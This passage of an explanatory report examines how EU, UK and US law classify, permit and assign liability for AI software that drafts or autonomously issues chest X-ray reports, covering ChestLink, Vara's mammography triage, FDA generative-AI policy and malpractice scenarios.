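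ChestLink is in class IIb. Hardian Health hadn't seen Oxipit's technical file, but guesses that the company argued that a missed abnormality could cause a serious decline in a patient's health but not death. Hardian Health finds this reasonable because it is hard to call any finding critical on an X-ray that can wait three months in a backlog, and because emergency patients with a suspected critical condition should be having a CT scan anyway.

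That argument is weaker for lung cancer. The missed cancers in the study by Quekel and colleagues typically went undiagnosed for more than a year, and a delay that long could be fatal. One example in the Coordination Group's draft calls cancer a critical disease, and another puts software that analyses images for melanoma, a skin cancer, in class III. A manufacturer could still reach class IIb by arguing that clearing an X-ray only drives the patient's care and isn't a diagnosis. The table is illustrative and the guidance isn't binding, so the class depends partly on which argument a notified body accepts.

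Draft reporting gives the software a smaller role, since a radiologist reads the image and signs the report. If the draft merely informs the radiologist, the table puts the software in class IIa whatever the patient's condition. But the group assigns class IIb to an app that detects abnormal heartbeats if its purpose is to guide a physician's diagnosis, and a draft report arguably does that too. A drafting product could therefore be in the same class as ChestLink. Hardian Health counted at least three other chest X-ray products in class IIb that didn't claim to be autonomous, so a buyer has to read a product's intended purpose to learn whether a radiologist must read the images, because the class doesn't show this.

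Rule 11 may soon change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving some medical software down to class I, which requires no notified body. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that the new wording would reserve the higher classes for software intended for "serious" or "critical" situations, and warns that it leaves too much room for interpretation. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, a Commission official said the aim was to match the class more closely to clinical risk. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote in December, so the old rule still applies. The reform would probably make little difference to autonomous reporting, because missing a cancer or a collapsed lung would be serious under either version.

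### What ChestLink's certificate proves

Oxipit announced the certificate on 28 March 2022. It first published the wrong document, a certificate for its quality management system, which caused some doubt about whether ChestLink had a CE mark. Hardian Health later saw the correct declaration and confirmed the mark. The notified body was TÜV Rheinland, which Hardian Health describes as notoriously strict.

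The certificate shows that TÜV Rheinland's auditors accepted Oxipit's evidence that ChestLink's benefits outweighed its risks for the stated purpose. The public couldn't check that judgement, because no peer-reviewed study of ChestLink existed at the time and EU rules don't oblige manufacturers to publish their data. The later Finnish and Danish results broadly support the claim of high sensitivity. But the share of wrong normal reports differed widely between them, and a hospital can't use the certificate to predict its own share.

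Oxipit must also update its clinical evaluation every year with data from hospitals that use the product, and the notified body audits it again.

### A second certificate, for mammograms

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received a class IIb certificate for software that reports some breast X-rays without a radiologist. Vara (2026) calls this autonomous triage. The software issues a normal report for examinations it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate covers only organised screening programmes, so it excludes women who have found a lump.

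That limit makes the safety case easier to make. Vara estimates that 97% of screening mammograms are normal, far more than the share of normal X-rays in any of the ChestLink studies.

The evidence for Vara's product is less direct than the announcement suggests. Vara points to PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. But according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, two radiologists still read the mammograms in PRAIM and chose when to use the AI. The study therefore shows that the software can help radiologists find cancer, but not how many cancers it would miss if it cleared mammograms alone. The notified body, which Vara hasn't named, may have seen other data.

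Vara's earlier certificates, for decision support and independent second reading, were also in class IIb, so the new certificate changed the intended purpose but not the class. Vara credits the new certificate largely to a monitoring system that returns a site to full radiologist reading if its results drift outside set limits. The company doesn't expect screening programmes to switch immediately and accepts that some national guidelines don't yet permit autonomous triage.

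### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, these include any AI medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, which means class IIa and above. Both ChestLink and a typical drafting product would therefore count as high-risk.

The most relevant duty is in Article 14, which requires manufacturers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people need to understand the system's limits, be able to override or stop it, and be aware of automation bias. For draft reporting, the overseer is the radiologist who signs. For autonomous reporting, the question is whether someone has to check each X-ray or only supervise the system as a whole.

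Vara takes the second view and argues that continuous monitoring provides the oversight. Article 14 gives this some support. Under it, oversight should be in proportion to a system's risks and level of autonomy, which would make little sense if the Act banned autonomy. The article also requires two people to verify each match made by certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by face recognition, and has no similar rule for medical devices. Still, monitoring would hardly count as effective oversight if nobody had the time or authority to act on the results. No regulator has had to rule on this, because the duty doesn't yet apply to medical devices.

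The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so ChestLink could stay exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which might affect products sold to some public hospitals.

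The Commission had wanted to take medical devices out of most of the Act. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the member states rejected this in May 2026. They agreed instead that the Commission could lift individual duties where device law already gives equal protection. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. Human oversight is among the duties it could limit, but only if it finds an equivalent in device law.

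### Why a hospital may still not be allowed to use it

A CE mark allows a company to sell a device across the EU, but each country largely decides who may practise medicine or interpret an X-ray. A hospital could therefore buy ChestLink legally and still break the law by letting it issue final reports.

Radiation law is the main obstacle. Under the EU's 2013 Euratom directive, a practitioner has clinical responsibility for each medical exposure to radiation, including the clinical evaluation of its outcome. Hardian Health takes this to mean that a trained human must be responsible for interpreting every X-ray. The wording may leave some room for autonomy, because a doctor can be responsible for work that someone or something else does. But each member state writes its own law to carry out the directive, so the same use of ChestLink could be legal in one country and illegal in another.

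### Do Britain's radiation rules prohibit autonomous reporting?

In Britain, a product needs approval from a body designated by the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator, although Hardian Health's account suggests that a company could instead register a CE-marked product through a British representative. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R) then govern the product's use. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, enforces them in England.

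Nash and colleagues state that autonomous reporting is "currently legally prohibited in the UK". They argue that IR(ME)R requires every X-ray to have an identified referrer, practitioner and operator, and that a human operator must sign the report. As their authority they cite the Care Quality Commission's guidance, not a particular regulation. Hardian Health came to the same conclusion in 2022 from the definitions in the regulations. Neither quotes a clause that expressly bans software from reporting, so the claim depends on how several duties fit together:

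1. The employer, usually an NHS trust, must ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each exposure.
2. Evaluation means interpreting the outcome of the exposure and its implications.
3. An operator is a person whom the employer has authorised to carry out practical aspects of an exposure, which include the evaluation.
4. Operators must have had suitable training, for example in anatomy and diagnostic radiology.

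Software isn't a person and can't complete the training. If ChestLink alone reported an X-ray, the evaluation would have no operator, and the trust would have failed in its duty. Nash and colleagues' claim is therefore a convincing interpretation of the rules, although "prohibited" suggests a more explicit ban than they show.

A trust might try to get around the problem by naming one radiologist as the operator for all of ChestLink's reports. That radiologist would be responsible for the interpretation of images they had never opened, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to evaluate each exposure. Alternatively, the doctor who requested the X-ray could evaluate it. British hospitals already let some doctors, such as those in emergency departments, interpret X-rays themselves and record the result in the patient's notes. ChestLink could assist such a doctor, but a human would still be reading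 every image. This arrangement wouldn't work for a GP who receives only the written report.

Draft reporting avoids the problem because the radiologist who signs the report is the operator. This appears to be true even if the radiologist approves a normal draft after a few seconds.

Nash and colleagues want IR(ME)R amended once the profession, regulators and others have agreed on a safety standard for the software. Allowing software to act as an operator might not be enough, because an evaluation also has to cover the implications of the X-ray, which software can't judge from the image alone. Parliament could solve this by leaving the implications to the GP, or by limiting autonomous reports to patients whose requests don't raise this problem. The MHRA is also reforming its rules for AI devices, but those rules cover the product, so changing them wouldn't by itself change who may evaluate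 an X-ray.

### Data protection and what patients must be told

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Nash and colleagues describe this as a right to opt out. Hardian Health says patients must give explicit consent unless national law permits the decision.

Hardian Health describes the law more accurately. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a general prohibition with exceptions, so it applies even if people don't invoke it. For decisions based on health data, the exceptions are explicit consent and a law that serves a substantial public interest.

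How much work the software saved would depend heavily on whether patients had to consent or could only opt out. In the invented GP clinic, it cleared 242 of 1,000 X-rays. That would fall to about 218 if one patient in ten opted out, and to 121 if the clinic needed consent and only half the patients gave it.

In the credit case, the court held that an automated score can itself be the decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A GP who has only the report also relies on it heavily, so it would be difficult for a hospital to argue that a normal report isn't a decision because the GP decides what to do next. The same reasoning might even apply to a draft that a radiologist signs without really checking it.

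Britain has since rewritten its version of Article 22, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, though Nash and colleagues cite the older text. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. The Act relaxes the limits on many kinds of decision but keeps strict limits on decisions that use health data. Where such decisions are allowed, organisations must tell people about them and let them contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A hospital that relied on signatures to keep its drafts outside these rules would have to show that its radiologists had examined the images.

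Nash and colleagues recommend more than a general notice. They want hospitals to label each AI report as such, explain the software's benefits and limits, and tell patients who is responsible for the diagnosis and how to get a radiologist's opinion. Patients would need this explanation before the X-ray, because the software may issue its report within minutes. A hospital could include it with the appointment letter, but many patients have their X-ray on the day their GP requests it, and others are too ill to weigh the choice.

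### What the professional bodies say

When ChestLink came out, the Royal College of Radiologists' reporting standards said that a human should always check AI output, according to Hardian Health, which suggested that the college might want to revise them. The standards aren't law, but a trust that ignored them would find it harder to defend its procedures to an inspector. Nash and colleagues propose that the college, the College of Radiographers, regulators, companies, patients and the doctors who request X-rays work out a common position.

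The European Society of Radiology has been more open to autonomous use. In 2024 it joined four other radiology societies, from North America, Australia and New Zealand, in a statement on buying and monitoring AI. The statement treats autonomous use as possible and discusses how to judge whether a product is suitable for it. It doesn't endorse any product or authorise hospitals to use AI in ways their national law doesn't allow.

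## What do American rules allow?

No company appears to have FDA permission to sell software that reports chest X-rays without a radiologist. As of early December 2026, none seems to have permission to sell software that drafts full reports either. Three companies have breakthrough designations for drafting products, but a designation does not allow them to sell the product. American hospitals can buy AI that flags urgent X-rays or marks suspicious areas on them.

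### Device categories and routes to market

The FDA divides medical devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). A company with a new device usually takes one of three routes:

- In a 510(k), the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device.
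- A De Novo request is for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. If the FDA grants it, the device gets its own category, and later products can use it as their predicate.
- Premarket approval is for class III devices. The company has to prove safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical trials.

Most imaging AI goes through a 510(k). The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) covers four categories of radiology software, each with its own regulation:

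| Category | What the software does | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Alerts clinicians to an image that may be urgent | 892.2080 |
| Detection | Marks suspicious areas | 892.2070 |
| Diagnosis | Helps to characterise an abnormality, such as a lump that may be cancer | 892.2060 |
| Detection and diagnosis | Does both | 892.2090 |

One program can need several clearances. According to AuntMinnie's *AZmed secures two FDA clearances for its AI chest x-ray software*, the FDA cleared AZchest once for detecting lung nodules and again for triaging X-rays that may show air or fluid around the lung.

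Neither way of reporting fits these categories well. Triage software leaves every image in the radiologist's queue, and the other three categories cover software that helps someone read the image. Software that issued final normal reports would have a new intended use and therefore no predicate, so its maker would need a De Novo request or premarket approval. Drafting software writes a complete interpretation, whereas a detection aid that draws a box around a shadow leaves the interpretation to the radiologist. A drafting company could argue that its product is a detection aid that writes in sentences, but this difference weakens the argument.

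### The precedent of diabetic eye screening

The FDA has already let software make a diagnosis without a specialist reviewing the images. In April 2018 it granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. In a study of 900 patients, the software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

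Those figures show that the FDA doesn't expect autonomous software to be nearly perfect. ChestLink's sensitivity in Denmark was much higher (99.1%). If a quarter of the people screened had the eye disease, about 4.5% of the eye software's negative results would be wrong. For ChestLink's normal reports, the share that were wrong was 7.7% in Denmark and 0.5% in Finland.

But missing diabetic retinopathy is usually less dangerous than missing an abnormality on a chest X-ray. The eye disease tends to progress slowly, and a yearly test gives another chance to find it. Many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations, so the alternative to the software is often no test. A chest X-ray can show dozens of diseases, some urgent, in a patient who already has symptoms, and doctors don't routinely schedule another after a normal result. In most American hospitals, a radiologist would read the X-ray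 if the software didn't.

A company could follow the eye-screening precedent more closely by seeking permission to screen healthy adults for one disease, such as tuberculosis. That would be easier to justify than a general report of "no abnormality", but it would do little to help a hospital with a backlog of X-rays from sick patients.

### Three designations for draft reporting

In March 2026, the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to Cognita CXR, a vision-language model from a unit of Mosaic Clinical Technologies. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that it may have been the first generative AI model in radiology to get one. Aidoc's First Read followed in June, according to *Aidoc receives FDA breakthrough designation for AI radiology report drafting tool* (Iversen, 2026), and Harrison.ai's drafting software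 received one in November. All three are for chest X-rays.

To qualify for the FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program, a device must have the potential to diagnose or treat a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively. It must also meet one of several other conditions, such as having no approved alternative. The FDA needs only a reasonable expectation that the device will work, so a company can apply with early data. A company whose device qualifies gets faster advice and priority review, but it still can't sell the device until the FDA clears or approves it or grants a De Novo request.

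The Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) reproduces a June article that found no FDA authorisation for the drafting tools it discussed, from Cognita, Aidoc, Harrison.ai and the start-up Voio. In September, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, none of them generative. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a possible exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to talk to patients, but its medical decisions follow a fixed protocol. A drafting model has no such protocol, because the text it generates is the medical output.

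DeepHealth built its detection software on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The FDA still cleared the software as a detection aid, so the type of AI isn't the obstacle. Using the same model to write reports would be a different intended use.

Some American patients already have reports that began as AI drafts. In the study by Huang and colleagues, Northwestern Medicine used drafts for thousands of X-rays, with software it had built itself. The FDA mainly regulates companies that market devices, and its authority over software that a hospital makes for its own patients is less clear.

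### The FDA's two axes of risk

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance took years to follow.

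The FDA suggests judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how bad the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence: giving information without pointing to an action, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The consequences range from limited to severe.

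In the FDA examples that Innolitics describes, advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat is less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke. The FDA also intends to judge what an output does in practice, so a company can't make an instruction count as less directive by adding "talk to your doctor".

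The FDA doesn't place chest X-ray reporting on this grid, so the positions below are an interpretation. The paper is about generative AI, which would include drafting models but probably not a classifier like ChestLink. The two axes still make sense for a classifier, since neither depends on how the software works.

| Use | How independently the software acts | Consequences of relying on a wrong output |
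|---|---|---|
| Draft for a radiologist to check and sign | Directs the radiologist towards a conclusion | Potentially severe, but a specialist can compare the draft with the image |
| Autonomous normal report for an outpatient | Acts alone | Serious, because the doctor who ordered the X-ray may have only the text |
| Autonomous normal report for an emergency patient | Acts alone | Severe, because a missed collapsed lung or pneumonia may need treatment within hours |

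If the FDA looks at practical effects, a maker of autonomous software has only a weak argument that a normal report is just information because a doctor decides what to do next. The report indicates that nothing on the X-ray needs attention, and a doctor without the image can't check this. The FDA seems aware of the problem, since according to Innolitics it may put tools for patients higher on the consequences axis because patients can't check the output. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI* reports that in 2020 two radiology societies doubted that the FDA could provide reasonable assurance at all that software used alone in radiology is safe.

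Draft reporting's place on the axis is less certain. Lenz explains that a wrong output is more likely to cause harm when there is less oversight. But Bernstein's experiment showed that a radiologist's check can be weak, and a draft that someone signs at a glance belongs much closer to the autonomous end than its intended use suggests.

Covington notes that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to classes I to III. So a company can't yet use the grid to work out which study to run.

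### Testing software as if it were a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" to generative devices, modelled on how doctors are assessed, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The reasoning is that nobody can test an open-ended device, or a doctor, on every possible case. Companies would test the finished product as hospitals would use it, rather than the foundation model on its own.

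The first stage is benchmarking, or running large numbers of standard tests outside patient care. The FDA lists ten areas to test, and those most relevant to chest X-rays include recognising urgent problems, expressing uncertainty, making measurements, giving the same answer when a test is repeated and performing equally well in different groups of patients. The list also includes automation bias, though a company can measure it only by testing people who use the software.

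The FDA recognises that public benchmarks can give misleading results if a model was trained on the test cases. This is a risk for drafting models because developers often train them on the same public X-ray collections that the benchmarks use.

Clinical confirmation comes next. Innolitics lists five methods, in order of increasing rigour, and most resemble studies of chest X-ray software that researchers have already done:

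- A company can test the device on past patients' data, as the Danish researchers did with ChestLink.
- It can run the device in the background without showing clinicians the results, much as in the Moscow screening study.
- It can use actors as patients, which is of little use for X-rays.
- It can ask clinicians to judge the output, as researchers did with drafts in Seoul and at the Mayo Clinic.
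- It can run a prospective study, such as the randomised comparison by Bai and colleagues in China.

A prospective study might not be necessary for every device, but only a study in which radiologists work with AI drafts can show how many errors remain after they sign off.

When an output has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The median clinician is a reasonable standard for drafts but too lenient for autonomous normal reports, because the software's misses add to the radiologists' own.

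### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The paper's most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitored it more closely afterwards. The company could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift, a change in performance after deployment.

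Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to AI companies, strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version of a product at one moment and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can reveal failures nobody predicted. But monitoring finds errors only after patients have been exposed to them. The trade is easier to defend for drafts, because radiologists' corrections continually provide evidence of mistakes. To get such evidence for autonomous normal reports, a hospital would have to pay someone to read X-rays the software had already cleared.

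On 1 April 2026, the FDA refused a more radical version of the idea. Harrison.ai had petitioned it in October 2025 to exempt some detection, diagnosis and triage software from the 510(k) process if the manufacturer already had a clearance for a similar device and monitored its products after sale. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency's reasons included varying performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency as doubting that one clearance proves a manufacturer proficient even in the processes behind that device.

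The refusal of the petition is consistent with the August paper, since the petition would have removed the FDA's review and the paper suggests only making it less demanding. Lenz writes that the FDA has previously said data collected after a product goes on sale could make up for uncertainty, but has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

The FDA prefers predetermined change control plans, which give a company advance permission for specified updates. Qure.ai has one for its chest X-ray detection software, according to AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software*. Such a plan can let a company improve a detector without another clearance, but not turn it into an autonomous reporter.

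### What doctors and companies want

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them and to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a medical device. That exclusion probably wouldn't help companies that report X-rays, because the 2016 law exempting some decision-support software doesn't exempt software that analyses medical images.

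The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, called for oversight based on risk. The American College of Radiology said it was preparing a response, but it had set out much of its position in February in its comments on Harrison.ai's petition. It wanted the primary users of exempted software to be people qualified to interpret the images without it, and recommended the same safeguard for similar radiology software. AI drafts signed by a radiologist meet that condition, but autonomous reports sent to a primary care doctor usually wouldn't.

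The college also warned that hospitals get no dedicated payment for checking or monitoring AI, and that small practices would have to trust the manufacturer. It considers the FDA's database of device problems, which relies on complaints, inadequate for AI. A radiologist who disagrees with the software usually writes the correct report, and nobody records the software's mistake. The college wants manufacturers of exempted devices to join an independent national registry instead.

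The college also suggested that if all users were qualified readers, the FDA could rely more on the software's accuracy alone and less on studies of whether it improves their reading. This is harder to reconcile with the evidence. Experienced radiologists also follow wrong AI output, so accuracy alone wouldn't show whether a drafting product was safe for them to use.

The American College of Radiology has begun setting its own standards. Its council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI in May (The Cancer Letter, *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter*, 2026). In December it launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI, which Imaging Technology News calls the world's first (*ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). Neither the parameter nor the programme can replace FDA authorisation of a product.

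### Does the FDA have the authority?

The FDA says its paper doesn't address whether the agency's existing legal powers cover the ideas. Lenz thinks they mostly cover the proposals for testing before sale, but that the proposals for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. Earlier, the device industry's lobby group AdvaMed had argued that the FDA's current capabilities were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

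A deeper problem is that the FDA regulates devices and the states regulate doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. This matters more for autonomous reporting than for drafts, because a state-licensed radiologist still signs a draft. The FDA has regulated an autonomous diagnostic device since 2018, but authorising a product for one disease doesn't settle whether the agency can assess software's general competence as a state board assesses a doctor's.

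The FDA might act even without a clear answer. According to Covington, the agency accepted its first predetermined change control plans in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

### State licences and Medicare payments

Even with FDA permission, a hospital would have to consider state law. States allow only licensed people to practise medicine, which they usually define to include diagnosis. California, for example, makes it a crime to diagnose an ailment without a licence. Software can't hold a licence, and the American Medical Association's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* shows that the association opposes changing this.

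These laws don't necessarily prohibit autonomous reporting. Clinics have used IDx-DR for years, with a licensed doctor responsible for the patient's care. American laboratories also release many routine blood results without a doctor checking each one. A hospital could argue that an autonomous normal report is the same kind of test result. But American medicine has long treated reading an X-ray as a doctor's work, and a state medical board might still do so.

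Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays separately for taking an X-ray and for interpreting it. To be paid for the interpretation, a doctor must personally interpret the image and provide a written report. Medicare's rules for hospitals let medical staff decide which X-rays need a radiologist, but whoever interprets an X-ray must sign the report. If software reported an X-ray without a doctor, the hospital could probably still charge for taking the image, but not for interpreting it.

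The fee for interpreting a standard chest X-ray is only about $10. If software reported 100 Medicare patients' X-rays without a radiologist, the radiology practice would lose about $1,000. It would save a little over three hours of the radiologist's time, assuming two minutes per X-ray. That would be worthwhile only if the radiologist could use the time for better-paid work, or if the practice couldn't otherwise keep up. With draft reporting, the practice keeps the whole fee, provided the radiologist actually interprets the image.

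A new billing code could change this calculation. Autonomous eye screening has had its own code since 2021, and Medicare pays for it. The American College of Radiology says a permanent code normally requires any necessary FDA clearance, widespread use and strong published evidence. Widespread use of an autonomous chest X-ray product would be hard to achieve while hospitals lost money on each report.

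## Who is responsible when a report is wrong?

If a radiologist signs an AI draft that misses a cancer, the radiologist and the hospital are normally liable for the error. If software issues the report alone, the patient has to claim against the hospital or the manufacturer. No court appears to have decided either kind of case involving a chest X-ray. In April 2026 Nash and colleagues wrote that there was no established framework for errors made by AI, and that future court cases would help settle who is liable. Patients may still have made complaints that never led to a judgment. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice cases settle out of court, and that the others can take years.

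### One missed cancer, four possible defendants

Suppose the 64-year-old smoker from earlier gets a report of "no abnormality". Fourteen months later, a CT scan shows that the lump behind the left collarbone was a cancer, which has now spread. In one version of the case a radiologist signed an AI draft, and in the other the software issued the report alone. This is what the patient would have to prove about each possible defendant:

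| Defendant | Draft reporting | Autonomous reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | A competent radiologist would have found the lump | Usually no claim, because no radiologist read the X-ray |
| Hospital | Its radiologist was negligent, or it left too little time for checking drafts | It was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring the software |
| Manufacturer | The software was defective, and its draft contributed to the miss | The software was defective |
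| GP | A competent GP would have investigated further despite the report | The same |

American patients often sue several parties at once. Stempniak's *Patient sues teleradiology firm, claiming CT misread delayed critical stroke care* describes a complaint in Georgia against a hospital, a company that reads images remotely and a telemedicine firm.

Claims against the radiologist, the hospital and the GP are normally for negligence. In both England and the United States, the patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused harm. English doctors meet the standard if a responsible body of doctors would support what they did and that support has a logical basis. A judge decides this without a jury. American rules vary by state, but the standard is usually what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and a jury often decides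 whether the doctor met it after hearing expert witnesses.

Even an inexcusable miss may not lead to compensation, because the patient must also show that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference. In the English case of *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a GP wrongly told a man that a cancerous lump was harmless. The delay cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. He lost his case because he would probably not have survived ten years even with a prompt diagnosis.

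The smoker could have the same problem. If prompt treatment would have given a 60% chance of a cure, the smoker can show that a cure was more likely than not. If the chance was only 45%, an English court would probably award nothing for losing it, though it might award compensation for extra pain or treatment. Many American states do compensate patients for a lost chance.

### Why the radiologist who signs is responsible

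A radiologist who signs a report assures the GP that a qualified person has interpreted the image. The radiologist could have rejected the AI's draft, and the GP and patient rely on that check. Hospitals already apply the same principle when a senior radiologist signs a trainee's report. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* states that most legal experts consider the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists, and that the patient may also be able to sue the employing hospital.

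The radiologist can't escape a claim just by pointing out that the draft said the lungs were clear. The court would still ask whether a competent radiologist would have found the lump. Expert witnesses could reasonably disagree about a one-centimetre lump half hidden by a collarbone, and the radiologist might win. But the patient's lawyer would want to know how long the radiologist had looked at the X-ray, and computer records of this could weaken the defence. In the Singapore study described earlier, radiologists took eight seconds or less to sign a quarter of the X-rays that the software had classed as normal.

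AI may eventually raise the standard that radiologists are held to. If most departments use software that reliably finds such lumps, a radiologist could be negligent for working without it. MedTech Europe (2022), which represents manufacturers, says hospitals could also be liable for failing to adopt AI that improves care. Its members would benefit from that liability. The software would also need much better evidence than most drafting models have today.

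### How AI changes jurors' minds

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein, who also led the earlier experiment with wrong AI verdicts, tested how jurors might judge a radiologist who had used AI. The participants were ordinary people acting as jurors (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Of them, 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed lung cancer (AuntMinnie, *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*).

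The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. These are the shares who sided with the patient:

| What jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its normal results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
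| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In both the brain-bleed case and the cancer case, jurors judged the radiologist most harshly for overruling a correct AI. An AI that made the same mistake didn't clearly help the radiologist, unless jurors in the brain-bleed case also heard how rarely its normal results were wrong. Telling jurors the error rates had smaller effects in the cancer case, and with about 136 people per version, those effects could be due to chance.

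Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and that seeing its error rates reminds them it makes mistakes. That explanation fits the 50% false-alarm rate well. The 1% figure may instead have made the AI seem so reliable that people assumed anything it missed must have been hard to see.

A radiologist who deletes a correct description of the lump from an AI draft has overruled the AI, whereas one who signs a draft that omits the lump has only agreed with it. A radiologist worried about being sued therefore has a reason to leave doubtful findings in the report. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns in Penn State's account that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests.

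The same team published a second experiment in *Nature Health* in March 2026, about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had detected. Penn State reports that the researchers randomly assigned 282 people to read one of two versions of the case. Nearly 75% decided against the radiologist when the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Reading the image first could therefore protect radiologists in court and may also reduce automation bias, but it takes more time.

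Participants in these experiments read short summaries and didn't deliberate with other jurors or hear opposing experts. The results also have little bearing on England, where a judge would decide the case.

### When no radiologist was involved

If an autonomous report is wrong, the hospital is the most obvious defendant in a negligence claim, because it chose the software and decided which patients' X-rays to give it. MedTech Europe accepts that hospitals may be liable if they fail to train staff or provide updates and maintenance. The patient's lawyer could also ask whether the hospital had tested the software on its own X-rays, used it only on eligible patients and kept checking its results. A hospital would find it hard to defend skipping the supervised stage that Oxipit recommends. An English trust would also face the problem that autonomous reporting is probably unlawful in England.

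But the patient also has to show that the carelessness caused the lump to be missed. Suppose the hospital never audited the software, but an audit would have found an acceptable error rate. Even with the audit, the software would have cleared this X-ray, so the claim would probably fail.

Some patients could therefore be left without a negligence claim even if everyone had been careful. In the invented GP clinic, software cleared 242 X-rays and was wrong about two. If one of those two showed a lump that a competent radiologist would have found, the patient would have had a good claim had a radiologist missed it, but might have none when the software missed it, because the hospital had chosen good software and monitored it properly.

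A court could close this gap by holding the hospital to the standard of a competent radiologist, whether a person or an AI wrote the report. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes another option, treating the AI as a subordinate whose errors the hospital must answer for. Both options go further than the usual rule, which makes an employer liable for a person's negligence. The review also says that the developer is liable when a hospital uses an autonomous tool correctly. That is reasonable, but no general rule of English or American law makes the developer automatically liable in that case.

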